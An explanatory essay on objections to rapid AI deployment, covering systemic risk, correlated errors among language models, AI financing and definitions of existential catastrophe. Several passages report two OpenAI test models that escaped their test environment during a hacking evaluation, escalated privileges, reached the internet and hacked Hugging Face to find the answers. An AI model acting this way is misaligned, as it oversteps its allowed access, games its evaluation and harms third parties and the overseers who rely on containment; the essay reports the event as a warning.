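# Objections to rapid AI deployment: systemic risk, existential risk, concentrated power and weakened institutions

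## Who objects to rapid AI deployment, and to what

Rapid AI deployment means putting artificial intelligence (AI) to wide use faster than people can test its effects and institutions can adjust. Those who object to it include computer scientists, lawyers, economists, politicians, clergy and many people who build AI. They disagree about a lot, and some think others are worried about the wrong thing, but four concerns keep coming up: failures could spread through connected systems, humanity could die out or permanently lose control of its future, a few people could gain power that nobody can check, and institutions such as courts and science could stop working.

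### The technology and its spread

Most of the argument is about general-purpose AI. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines this as AI that can do a variety of tasks, rather than one specialised job such as playing chess. The large language models behind chatbots like ChatGPT are the most familiar examples. Developers train a neural network, which is a huge set of adjustable numerical connections, on text, images and other data until it picks up the patterns. Because the model learns its skills this way instead of having them written by hand, new abilities sometimes surprise its developers, and nobody understands its inner workings well.

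An AI agent is a model of this kind with tools, such as a memory, a web browser and a computer for running programs. The user sets a goal in ordinary language, and the agent plans and acts over many steps with little supervision.

AI now writes a large share of the code at leading technology companies, finds security flaws that human experts had missed, and solves long-unsolved mathematical problems. Morris (2026), in *VET*, listed all of these abilities in June, and the systems have improved since. Use has also spread fast, though unevenly. According to Interia Geekweek's *1,2 mld osób korzysta z ChatGPT tygodniowo*, OpenAI counts 1.2 billion weekly users of its chatbot, ChatGPT, up from a billion in July 2026. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) reports that 17.8% of working-age people worldwide used AI in the first quarter, compared with 31.3% in the United States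 and 70.1% in the United Arab Emirates.

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what people want. Bengio and colleagues note that the word can refer to the intentions of a developer, a user, a community or society as a whole, and a system that serves its owner perfectly may still harm everyone else.

Development is also distinct from deployment. Development means building a system, which involves collecting data, training the model for weeks or months on tens of thousands of chips or more, and then refining it. Deployment means putting the system to use. A hospital that delays an AI diagnostic tool slows deployment but not development. Some campaigners want to slow development instead. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, explained in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it wanted to halt the training of stronger models and did not object to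 the use of systems already on the market. In practice the two stages overlap, because AI companies use new models internally before releasing them to the public.

### Four concerns, with an example of each

Systemic risk is the risk that a failure spreads through connections or shared dependence until a whole system stops working. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* describes a mild case from 2026. The US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and within hours Anthropic had switched both off for every customer. Nothing had malfunctioned, but everyone who had built work around the models lost them at the same moment. A technical fault or a cyberattack could have the same effect.

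An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. One much-discussed route to it is loss of control, in which AI systems act against people's wishes and nobody can stop or correct them. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported a small event that points in this direction: in July 2026, two OpenAI test models got out of their test environment, reached the open internet and hacked another company. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the models were taking a test of hacking skill. They exploited a previously unknown software flaw, gained extra privileges, reached a machine with internet access and inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, might hold the answers. OpenAI interpreted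 the evidence as showing that the models were extremely focused on solving the test. The event is a long way from catastrophe, but it shows a system pursuing a goal in a way its makers did not intend. It also happened during an internal evaluation, so a slower public release would not have prevented it.

Concentration of power is a shift of economic, political or military power to a few people or organisations, with weaker checks on them. TVN24's *Już nie moda, a trend. Ponad miliard tygodniowo* reports that Google's Gemini app has about a billion monthly users and Meta's assistant more than a billion, while ChatGPT has a billion weekly. The executives of three American companies therefore decide what the assistants used by a large part of humanity will and will not do. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which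 makes it hard for newcomers to compete. The three companies' power is not yet unchecked, because they compete with each other and users can leave.

Institutional degradation happens when an institution loses its ability to do its work, keep public trust or correct its own mistakes. "Institution" here means a lasting set of roles, rules and shared purposes, such as science or the rule of law, rather than a single laboratory or court. Bengio and colleagues mention that students' heavy use of AI is undermining the validity of academic assessment. Employers value a degree because it shows that the holder learned something. If chatbots write students' essays, a university can keep awarding degrees, but those degrees become weaker evidence of learning.

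### Accidents, misuse and structure

Several of these examples involve neither a malicious user nor a broken machine, so they don't fit well into the older categories of AI risk. In the 2010s analysts mostly spoke of misuse (someone uses AI to make fake videos or guide a bomb-carrying drone) and accidents (a self-driving car misreads the road and crashes). Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that both categories focus on the last step in a chain of causes. They proposed adding a "structural" perspective, which looks at how a technology changes the situation in which people act and how that situation shapes the technology.

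Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate this with the European railways before the First World War. Mobilisation ran on interlocking timetables, so governments had to decide quickly and could not mobilise partially. On one prominent interpretation, this helped to bring on a war that many of the participants saw as defensive, even though the trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians still dispute the railways' role. They also offer a test for structural causes, which is to ask whether the danger would have gone away if one person had behaved differently. If it would have stayed about the same, the cause is structural. Similarly, after an avalanche it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set it off.

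AI can change the pressures that countries and companies face, and such pressures can also make AI systems less safe. For example, AI could help one country to track another's missiles and submarines. The second country, fearing that it could no longer retaliate after an attack, would feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis, even if no AI system ever fired a weapon. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018 to show how pressure on a company can affect safety. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, although commentators had first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking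 of cutting the unit.

The Uber case was at once an accident, a reckless choice and a product of competition, so the three categories work better as questions to ask about an event than as mutually exclusive labels. The structural question bears most on haste, because a company that slows down alone may lose ground to its rivals, and appeals to its conscience do not change that. Bengio and colleagues still use an altered version of the scheme, sorting risks into malicious use, malfunctions and "systemic risks". They count lost jobs and weakened human autonomy as systemic risks, which is a wider use of "systemic" than the one above.

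### The statements of 2023

Public argument about the speed of AI development intensified in the spring of 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter of 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Developers and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. The signatories worried about propaganda, the loss of fulfilling jobs, and machines that might outnumber and replace people, and they objected to leaving decisions about such risks to "unelected tech leaders". The letter has 31,810 signatures, including that of Yoshua Bengio, one of the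 founders of modern AI, but the laboratories did not pause.

Two months later, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) presented a starker, single-sentence statement that ranked the danger of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The heads of three leading laboratories signed it (Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic), but Meta's leaders did not. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, also signed.

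The sentence contains no probability, date or remedy, which surely helps explain why so many people could sign it. Morris notes that some signatories may have meant only that the risk was above zero, perhaps over a very long time. The list is good evidence that leading experts take extinction seriously, but we can infer little from it about how likely any of them thinks it is.

### Two meanings of "skeptic"

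People use "AI skeptic" both for someone who doubts that AI works and for someone who doubts that haste is wise. The linguist Emily Bender, who doubts the technology, argues in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the term "artificial intelligence" does not refer to any coherent set of technologies and has served as marketing since researchers coined it in the 1950s. The psychologist Gary Marcus argues more narrowly that the present technical approach will never succeed and that developers should build in explicit knowledge and logic. Skeptics about haste, by contrast, often want to go slowly because they expect AI to become very capable. From here on, "skeptic" means someone who doubts that haste is wise.

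Morris, a computer scientist, offers a way to keep the two apart. She sorts opinions by whether they consider AI good or bad, how well they say it works, and how fast they expect it to advance and spread. She calls the view that AI is bad, powerful and fast-moving "Doom", and the view that it is bad, weak and slow to improve "Denial". She finds a tension in "Denial", since its adherents call AI useless yet fear its rapid adoption. The tension seems smaller than she suggests. A program that screens job applicants badly does more damage as more employers buy it, so a person can consistently doubt that AI works and object to its rapid adoption.

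Sweeping doubt about AI's abilities has become hard to defend, though, given what the systems now do. It may also be politically damaging. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* argues that the left, by refusing to engage seriously with AI, has ceded to the right the debate about a real threat and a real opportunity.

### Who stands where

Researchers who fear losing control of AI disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is. Morris reports that Hinton has put the chance at 10%, 20% or even 50% in different interviews, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts it near 100%. These numbers are personal judgements, and the fivefold variation in Hinton's own estimates suggests how uncertain they are.

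Many scholars of law and ethics care more about harm that is already happening. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna stress racial bias that models absorb from their training data. *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions* (Hendrix, 2026) summarises an argument by the law professors Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey that AI erodes civic institutions even when it works as intended. Critics in this group often complain that talk of extinction draws attention away from such harm. As evidence against this, Morris cites a 2025 study by Hoes and Gilardi, which found that doom narratives raise people's fear of extinction without lowering their concern about other AI risks. The study concerns public opinion, so it leaves open whether such talk leads lawmakers and funders, who have limited time and money, to neglect present harm.

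Economists worry about jobs and market power. Bengio and colleagues write that economists are split on jobs, with some expecting new work to make up for the jobs that AI takes over and others expecting automation to cut employment and wages significantly. Evidence up to late 2025 showed no effect on overall employment but some decline in demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing. On market power, economists worry that AI may reward size and so favour companies that are already big. Harvard's Ash Center has published a related warning about power, resources and decisions being concentrated in an engineering elite.

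Political and religious leaders tend to raise several dangers together. In February 2024 the Elders, a group of former heads of state and other public figures, joined the Future of Life Institute in a letter that listed ungoverned AI alongside the climate crisis, pandemics and nuclear weapons. Pope Leo XIV told the cardinals soon after his election in May 2025 that AI posed new challenges for human dignity, justice and labour.

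Some of the objectors work in the AI industry. They include the executives who signed in 2023 and the 1,171 employees of AI companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support work on tools for controlling the pace of AI development.

Other people disagree with the skeptics and think that delay does more harm than haste. Morris's examples include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" and essays by Altman and Amodei that foresee great abundance and rapid cures for disease. Altman and Amodei also signed the extinction statement, which is consistent with their essays, since a technology powerful enough to bring those benefits might also be powerful enough to cause extinction. The practical case for speed rests on comparing AI with what people do now. If an AI system makes fewer diagnostic errors than doctors do, patients suffer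 while regulators wait for it to become perfect. Self-driving cars are the standard example. Morris says they have better safety records than human drivers, but public distrust and regulation have still slowed their rollout. The argument is strong where someone has made the comparison, as with the cars, but much weaker for uses whose effects nobody has measured, which are the ones that worry skeptics most.

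Another group doubts that change will come as fast as either side supposes. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI with electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal without behaving like a separate species. Morris thinks such views breed complacency, and cites how fast AI has advanced in mathematics and in finding security flaws. But AI can progress quickly in the laboratory while hospitals and ministries change slowly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan now expect both in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), with human and organisational change setting the pace.

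## Systemic risk and how harm spreads through connected systems

### Three uses of the term

After the financial crisis that began in 2007, the G20 governments wanted to know which banks and markets could damage the rest. Staff of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) and the Financial Stability Board (FSB) responded with *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009), which defines systemic risk as the risk of a disruption to financial services that is caused by damage to all or part of the financial system and could seriously harm the rest of the economy.

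A crash in share prices can make people poorer and even bring on a recession, but the IMF, BIS and FSB call it systemic only if it interrupts a financial service, for instance because weakened banks stop lending. To judge whether one firm's failure would be systemic, they look at its size, how easily other firms could do its work, and its links with them.

The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" in a different sense, which requires that the risk can spread but not that anything collapses. Point 65 of the European Commission's *Article 3* defines it as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they could harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental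 rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale "across the value chain", the line of companies that build products on a model and sell them on.

Bengio and colleagues use "systemic" in a third way. They apply it to lost jobs and weakened autonomy because both would result from widely deploying highly capable general-purpose AI across society and the economy. On autonomy, they cite early evidence that people who rely on AI tools think less critically and tend to accept the tools' output without enough scrutiny.

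The same event can therefore be systemic for a lawyer and not for a banker:

| Event | Finance | EU AI Act | Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software fails at a card-payment company and shops across a country have to close | Yes | No, since no advanced AI model played a part | No, for the same reason |
| A novice makes a chemical weapon with help from a leading AI model | Only if the attack disrupts financial services | Yes | No, they class it as malicious use |
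| Millions of office workers stop checking what AI tells them | No | Arguable | Yes |

Systemic risk, in the narrower sense given earlier, is the risk that a failure spreads until a whole system stops working. This is closest to the term's meaning in finance, but it also applies to hospitals and power grids.

### What the EU asks developers to assess

The AI Act obliges the developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it is vague about how. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) fills in the detail ("GPAI" stands for general-purpose AI). As CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, points out, developers may decline to sign the Code but still have to comply with the Act. Those who sign must always assess four risks:

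- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents, for instance because a model makes it much easier for a novice to obtain a weapon.
- Loss of control over a model.
- Large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe or do.

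Signatories also have to look for other risks to health, safety, security, rights and society. The Code's examples include major accidents, damage to critical infrastructure and concentration of power. A risk can qualify as systemic without the ability to set off a chain reaction, which is central to the financial idea. The Code lists that ability only as a "contributing" characteristic, alongside speed and irreversibility.

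Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed the academic literature on systemic risks as the EU defines them. Three researchers independently screened the titles and abstracts of 1,781 documents from academic databases, and the team kept 86. From these they identified 50 sources of risk, such as opaque models and unclear responsibility, and 13 categories of risk: control, democracy, discrimination, economy, environment, fundamental rights, governance, harms to non-humans, information, irreversible change, power, security, and warfare.

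The list is alphabetical, and the team did not judge whether any of the risks was plausible. A category's presence means that academics discuss it, and nothing more. The search was also bound to produce a broad list, because its terms included "existential risk", "extinction risk" and "societal impact" as well as "systemic risk". Uuk and colleagues do make one observation that separates most of this literature from finance: the harms tend to build up instead of arriving suddenly. (Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a member of the team, has argued elsewhere that such harms could accumulate into an existential catastrophe.)

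### Four ways for harm to spread

Contagion is the simplest mechanism, in which one failure causes the next through a direct link, as when a bank cannot repay a second bank, which then cannot repay a third. AI agents can create such links. If one company's purchasing agent misreads its stock records and orders ten times what it needs, the supplier's agent may raise production, buy materials and drive up prices for everyone else before a person looks at the original order.

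With shared dependence, one failure can harm people and organizations that have no link to each other, because they all rely on the thing that failed. When Anthropic switched off its two best models for every customer, a law firm and a laboratory with no connection to each other could lose them at the same moment. *Systemic Risk and the Financial System*, a chapter on finance, describes a "domino" and a "tsunami" model of systemic risk, names that fit contagion and shared dependence respectively.

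Feedback occurs when responses to a disturbance make it larger. Suppose an investment fund has £10 of its own money, borrows £90 and buys £100 of bonds. If bonds fall by 5%, the fund holds £95 of bonds against £90 of debt, so it has lost half its own money. To return to holding £10 of bonds for every £1 of its own money, it has to sell £45 of bonds. If many funds do this together, bond prices fall again and the funds have to sell more. The Bank of England warned about this kind of forced selling in the market for UK government debt after hedge funds had borrowed about £100 billion against their holdings, according to City AM's *Bank of England sounds alarm on leveraged hedge fund bond bets*.

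Thresholds explain why a system can look healthy until shortly before it fails. A hospital with ten spare beds can take ten extra patients almost as easily as two, but it has no bed for the eleventh. Spare capacity also changes over time. The IMF, BIS and FSB note that in a weak economy even the failure of a fairly unimportant firm can trigger a general loss of confidence, so a fixed list of dangerous firms would miss some.

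### A hundred hospitals

A small calculation shows how much shared dependence matters. Suppose that 100 hospitals use AI software to sort emergency patients, and that each hospital has a 1% chance of a serious software failure each year. Suppose also that if the software fails at up to 19 hospitals, the others can take in all their patients, but that they can't if it fails at 20 or more.

The expected number of failures is 100 × 0.01, or one a year, whether the hospitals use 100 different suppliers or the same one.

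The chance of a disaster, however, depends on whether the failures are independent. If they are, the chance that exactly *k* hospitals fail in a year is C(100, *k*) × 0.01^*k* × 0.99^(100−*k*), where C(100, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* hospitals out of 100. Summing this for *k* from 20 to 100 gives the chance that at least 20 fail, about 2.5 in 10^20, which is effectively zero. Even this is too high, since failures in the same year need not happen on the same day. If all the hospitals depend on one supplier whose failure stops them all, the chance of a disaster is 1%.

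No hospital manager would see the difference, because each hospital's own risk is 1% in both cases. With independent software, at least one hospital fails in about 63% of years, while with a shared supplier, no hospital fails in 99 years out of 100. A regulator who counts incidents will therefore probably prefer the shared supplier, even though it is more dangerous.

Real hospitals fall in between. Suppose that nine-tenths of each hospital's risk is local and one-tenth comes from a component they all share, such as one underlying AI model. The chance of a disaster is then about 0.1%, nearly all of it from the shared component. Better local software would reduce everyday failures but barely change the chance of a disaster. Sharing can still have an advantage, because a big supplier can afford better engineers. If its system failed one year in a thousand instead of one in a hundred, patients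 would suffer a tenth as many failures on average, but the hospitals would have to weigh that against the chance of all their systems failing at once.

### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Buying from several suppliers protects well against outages, since a fire at one company's data centre does not shut down another's. It protects less well against wrong answers if the different models tend to make the same mistakes.

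Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, studied the extreme case in which everyone uses the same algorithm. They called this monoculture, after the farming of a single crop, which one disease can wipe out. Their mathematical model shows that monoculture can do harm even when no such shock hits the shared algorithm. If two firms hire from the same pool of applicants using the same ranking, the firm that chooses second has to take the next applicant on the list, even if the ranking is wrong about that person. If it used its own judgement, it would assess the remaining applicants independently. Each firm may gain by adopting an algorithm that is more accurate than its own staff, yet the two together may hire worse employees than if neither had adopted it.

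In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often different models make the same mistakes. They used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on another. For each pair of models, they looked at the questions both got wrong and counted how often both chose the same wrong answer. On the first leaderboard, the two models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. On the second, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

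Models from the same company agreed more, but more accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. This weakens the hope that variety will provide protection, because hospitals and banks will want the most accurate models. It also weakens the case for using one AI system to check another. When Kim and colleagues had one model grade others, it overrated those less accurate than itself, partly because it marked an answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake.

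They then simulated hiring with 20 models, 60 real CVs and 30 job descriptions. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those people may have been unsuited to the job, and good judges would agree about that, so the 20% does not measure error.

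The leaderboard figures also need some caution. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, and two people who misremember a fact will often choose the same one, so comparing models with pure chance makes them look more alike than comparing them with people might. The test format can also mislead. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from the models' overall skill, the strongest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on one small model. After correcting for this, Ali found that only a marginal pattern remained. This does not refute Kim and colleagues, who measured something different, but a shared tendency to choose the letter A would raise their figures.

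Forecasting avoids the problem of answer letters. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the predictions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together perfectly. Removing questions whose answers the models might have seen in training barely changed the result. Earlier research typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but those people were not answering the same 568 questions. Any group of forecasters will err together when something happens that nobody expected, so part of the 0.77 may reflect surprising events. The gap is still wide enough to suggest that asking three models is a good deal less useful than asking three people who think independently.

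Economists disagree about how much harm algorithmic monoculture causes. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) put an upper limit on the welfare that a hiring market can lose in one mathematical model, and concluded that monoculture there seems to pose no grave risk overall. Two members of Kim's team had argued earlier that monoculture can even help the average applicant, since people whom every firm wants can choose where to work. Both results concern totals and averages, so they do not rule out serious harm to a person whom every firm rejects for the same mistaken reason. They also do not cover hospital networks, where the danger is many failures on the same day.

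### Borrowing for AI

The financing of AI is a current test of whether harm spreads or is merely large. The Bank of England expects the hyperscalers, the few technology companies that run vast data centres, to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) says this is more than double the previous year's figure and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. World Journal's *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫* reports that the hyperscalers owe or have promised more than $4 trillion, including commitments that do not appear on their balance sheets, such as leases and guarantees.

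The companies are also tied together, which makes this risk systemic in a way that size alone would not. In its November *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the Bank of England called the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said that stress in one area had become more likely to spread to another. "Circular" means that money goes round among the same firms. Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026) gives the example of the chipmaker Nvidia, which backs the obligations of other companies in the AI supply chain. If one of them fails, Nvidia may have to pay its debts and may also lose its orders. The European Central Bank (ECB) warns in its *Financial Stability Review* (2026) that circular deals also make it hard to tell how much real demand there is.

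A sharp fall in AI shares in the autumn was a partial test of systemic risk. In one week in November, companies on the Nasdaq exchange lost over $4 trillion in market value, though they later regained some of it. The Bank of England found that some hedge funds responded to the fall by cutting their borrowing, which amplified the price swings to some extent. It also found that the effects on other markets were limited and that the UK financial system was resilient. By the 2009 definition, the fall was not a systemic event.

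The autumn showed only that the financial system can withstand a shock of that size, and a worse fall could turn out differently. World Journal reports the Bank's concern that investors who lose heavily on shares might have to sell other assets, including government bonds, which would raise borrowing costs for people with no stake in AI. The ECB thinks euro area banks have little direct exposure to a fall in AI assets but could suffer through their close links with investment funds and other non-banks.

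This risk also complicates the case for slower deployment. Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026) reported in July that the Bank believes investors' bets will pay off only if many businesses adopt AI profitably. Companies have already borrowed the money, so if adoption slowed now, lenders might decide they would not be repaid, and the slowdown could set off the crash it was meant to prevent. Skeptics could fairly reply that companies should not have borrowed so much so quickly.

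### Software flaws and AI-assisted attacks

AI has made it much easier to find weaknesses in software. Bengio and colleagues mention a competition in which an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real programs. Defenders can use this ability to repair their systems, and attackers can use it to break in. In February Bengio and colleagues were unsure which side would gain more, and in July the Bank of England still could not tell. By November the ECB was more worried that attackers could gain the advantage. EconoTimes' *ECB says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks* (2026), which covers the ECB's study, Wendelborn's *Decoding the cyber-AI nexus* (2026), lists cheaper attack tools, unequal access to the best models and dependence on outside providers among the reasons.

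According to Kurir's *Veštačka inteligencija ubrzava sajber napade*, the study also argues that AI agents increase the number, speed and sophistication of attacks and let less skilled people carry them out. Attackers can download cheap open models and remove the safeguards, while banks have to pay for expensive models, accept slower systems and follow strict rules before they change anything. AI helps banks repair flaws faster, but new flaws turn up so quickly that their staff struggle to keep pace.

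Most of this describes harm that is large but not systemic. A thousand break-ins at a thousand unconnected firms do a lot of damage, but none of them causes another, and the firms can recover one by one. So a count of newly found flaws is a poor measure of systemic risk. A single flaw in a program that every bank uses may matter more than ten thousand flaws in programs that hardly anyone uses.

The danger of harm spreading comes mainly from shared suppliers. According to Kurir, banks in the euro area have so far had no great trouble with cyberattacks, and their outages result more often from faults at outside technology companies. But the banks rely on the same few companies, so one successful attack on a supplier could affect many of them. Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the Bank of England has reached a similar conclusion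 from recent failures of Microsoft's and Google's cloud services, and says financial firms should not depend on a single provider of critical software.

Software updates can spread harm too. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world, with no attacker involved. If AI keeps finding flaws, firms will have to update their software more often, and the Bank warned in July that these updates carry a risk of disruption, according to Cyprus Mail. A bank that delays an update to test it stays exposed to a known flaw, but installing it at once may crash the bank's systems at the same time as its competitors'. Deploying AI more slowly at banks would not remove this dilemma, because the attackers already have the models.

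### Whether the term is too broad

The term "systemic risk" covers bank runs, chemical weapons and lazy thinking, so it may be too broad to help anyone who has to make a decision. The legal scholar Theodoros Karathanasis makes this complaint about the AI Act in a paper summarised in Chair AI Regulation's *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP*. He finds "high-impact" and "significant impact" unclear and repetitive, and fears that developers will exploit the ambiguity, for example by admitting that a risk is significant while denying that it is "systemic".

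Hugging Face raised a different objection in *EU AI Act* (2024), its comments on the first draft of the Code. It argued that the list concentrated on remote dangers and almost entirely missed the most likely one, the commercial use of immature AI on an enormous scale. One of its examples was a global outage like CrowdStrike's, but caused by faulty AI-written code. The final Code only partly addresses this objection, since it mentions critical infrastructure among its examples but does not put such outages on the compulsory list. Hugging Face was less perceptive about loss of control, which it dismissed as speculative. Nineteen months later, two of OpenAI's test models broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face.

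A broad legal definition has some merit. Lawmakers want to prevent large harms however they arise, including those that don't spread, such as a chemical attack confined to one city. The four compulsory risks are also specific enough for a developer to test. Economists have little ground to criticize the definition, since the Atlanta Fed's *What is systemic risk anyway* (2009) observed that people in finance often used the term "systemic risk" with no precise definition in mind.

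This breadth is a bigger problem when someone has to choose a remedy, because different harms need different remedies. A second supplier protects hospitals against shared dependence on one supplier but does nothing about forced selling, which calls for limits on borrowing. Spare beds help keep hospitals below the threshold at which they become overwhelmed, and the power to disconnect a faulty system helps contain contagion. None of these measures does much about discrimination or the loss of critical thinking.

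The hospital example also suggests a gap in the EU's definition, which covers only risks specific to the most advanced models. The definition could include an advanced model with a few hundred users but exclude a less capable one that sorts patients in every hospital in a country, although other parts of the Act may apply to the second model. The Code tells developers to consider how many people and businesses use a model, but only once the model counts as advanced. For failures that spread, the number of hospitals that share a model matters at least as much as its capability, and the health ministry is more likely than the developer to know that number.

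## What makes a catastrophe existential

If every hospital in a country lost its software for a week, patients would die, but engineers could repair the system and ministers could learn from the failure. Humanity could not recover from an existential catastrophe in this way. The short definition given earlier was human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Extinction is fairly easy to define. It is harder to say what humanity's prospects are (most philosophers write "potential"), how much of them would have to be lost, and how anyone could know that the loss was permanent.

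### Potential, permanence and drastic loss

The philosopher Nick Bostrom started the discussion with *Existential Risks* (2002), which sorts risks by how many people they affect and how badly. It calls a risk "endurable" if its victims can recover or cope, and "terminal" if it kills them or irreversibly cripples their lives. A car theft, for example, is personal and endurable, while a genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are global and terminal. They would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom counted even a decade-long, Nazi-style Reich as endurable, because humanity could eventually recover from it.

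*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) revised the wording to "premature" extinction, because nothing lasts for ever, and to potential "for desirable future development". Bostrom measures that potential against "technological maturity", when humanity has nearly as much productive power and control over nature as it could ever have. Humanity can fail by dying out before reaching maturity, by surviving without ever reaching it, by reaching it in a "dismally and irremediably flawed" way, or by ruining its prospects afterwards.

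In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord gives a shorter definition of an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He understands this potential as all the futures still open to humanity, including those that depend on things nobody has invented yet. Choices can only close off futures, not add new ones, so any loss of potential is permanent by definition. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes Ord on how drastic the loss must be. He leaves the threshold vague but requires that very little potential remain. He also counts cases with "some remote chance of recovery", which is hard to reconcile with his account of potential, because if recovery is possible, the good futures are still open.

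The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves argues in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023) that if humanity's potential means the best future that is still possible, hardly anything reduces it. Even after extinction, a quantum fluctuation could in principle put humanity back together. A less fanciful example is a world dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown. The best future remains possible, yet the takeover is just the kind of event the concept of existential catastrophe should cover.

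Greaves therefore suggests defining the loss in terms of expected value, the average value of all possible futures weighted by their probability. Let *V* be the expected value of the future as things stand, *V*<sub>C</sub> its expected value if event *C* happens, and *V*<sub>X</sub> its expected value if humanity immediately and painlessly dies out. Then *C* is an existential catastrophe if

*V* − *V*<sub>C</sub> > α(*V* − *V*<sub>X</sub>),

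where α is a large fraction. Greaves considers both 90% and 50% reasonable. Suppose the future is worth 100 without the dictatorship, 2 under it and 0 after extinction. With a 1% chance of escape, the expected value after the takeover is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 2, or about 3. The takeover destroys 97% of the future's expected value and easily qualifies.

Ord had once favoured a similar definition. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (2015), Cotton-Barratt and Ord pointed out that Bostrom's wording gives no clear answer about a dictatorship that humanity might just escape. It seems wrong not to count such a regime as an existential catastrophe, but odd to call the loss permanent if people later escape. Under a definition based on expected value, the takeover is an existential catastrophe and the escape is a "eucatastrophe", J. R. R. Tolkien's word for a sudden turn for the better.

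One complication is that bad news also lowers expectations. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that AI has made permanent, though only its inner circle knows this. When the public finds out, its estimate of the future's value falls sharply, but the discovery itself has done no damage. She therefore prefers to calculate *V*<sub>C</sub> from what an event would cause, ignoring what it would only reveal. On that reading, the catastrophe happened at the takeover, even though nobody outside the circle could have known.

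### Three endpoints

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate three outcomes that people often run together.

- **Extinction** means that no living members of *Homo sapiens* remain. People live in scattered places and depend on modern infrastructure to different degrees, so anyone who predicts extinction has to explain what kills the last survivors. A disaster that wrecks every government on Earth is not enough.
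- **Irreversible collapse** means that people survive but permanently lose the capacity to maintain or rebuild a viable civilisation. They need not rebuild today's institutions for the collapse to count as reversible.
- **Permanent disempowerment** means that humanity loses meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term direction, along with every realistic means of getting it back.

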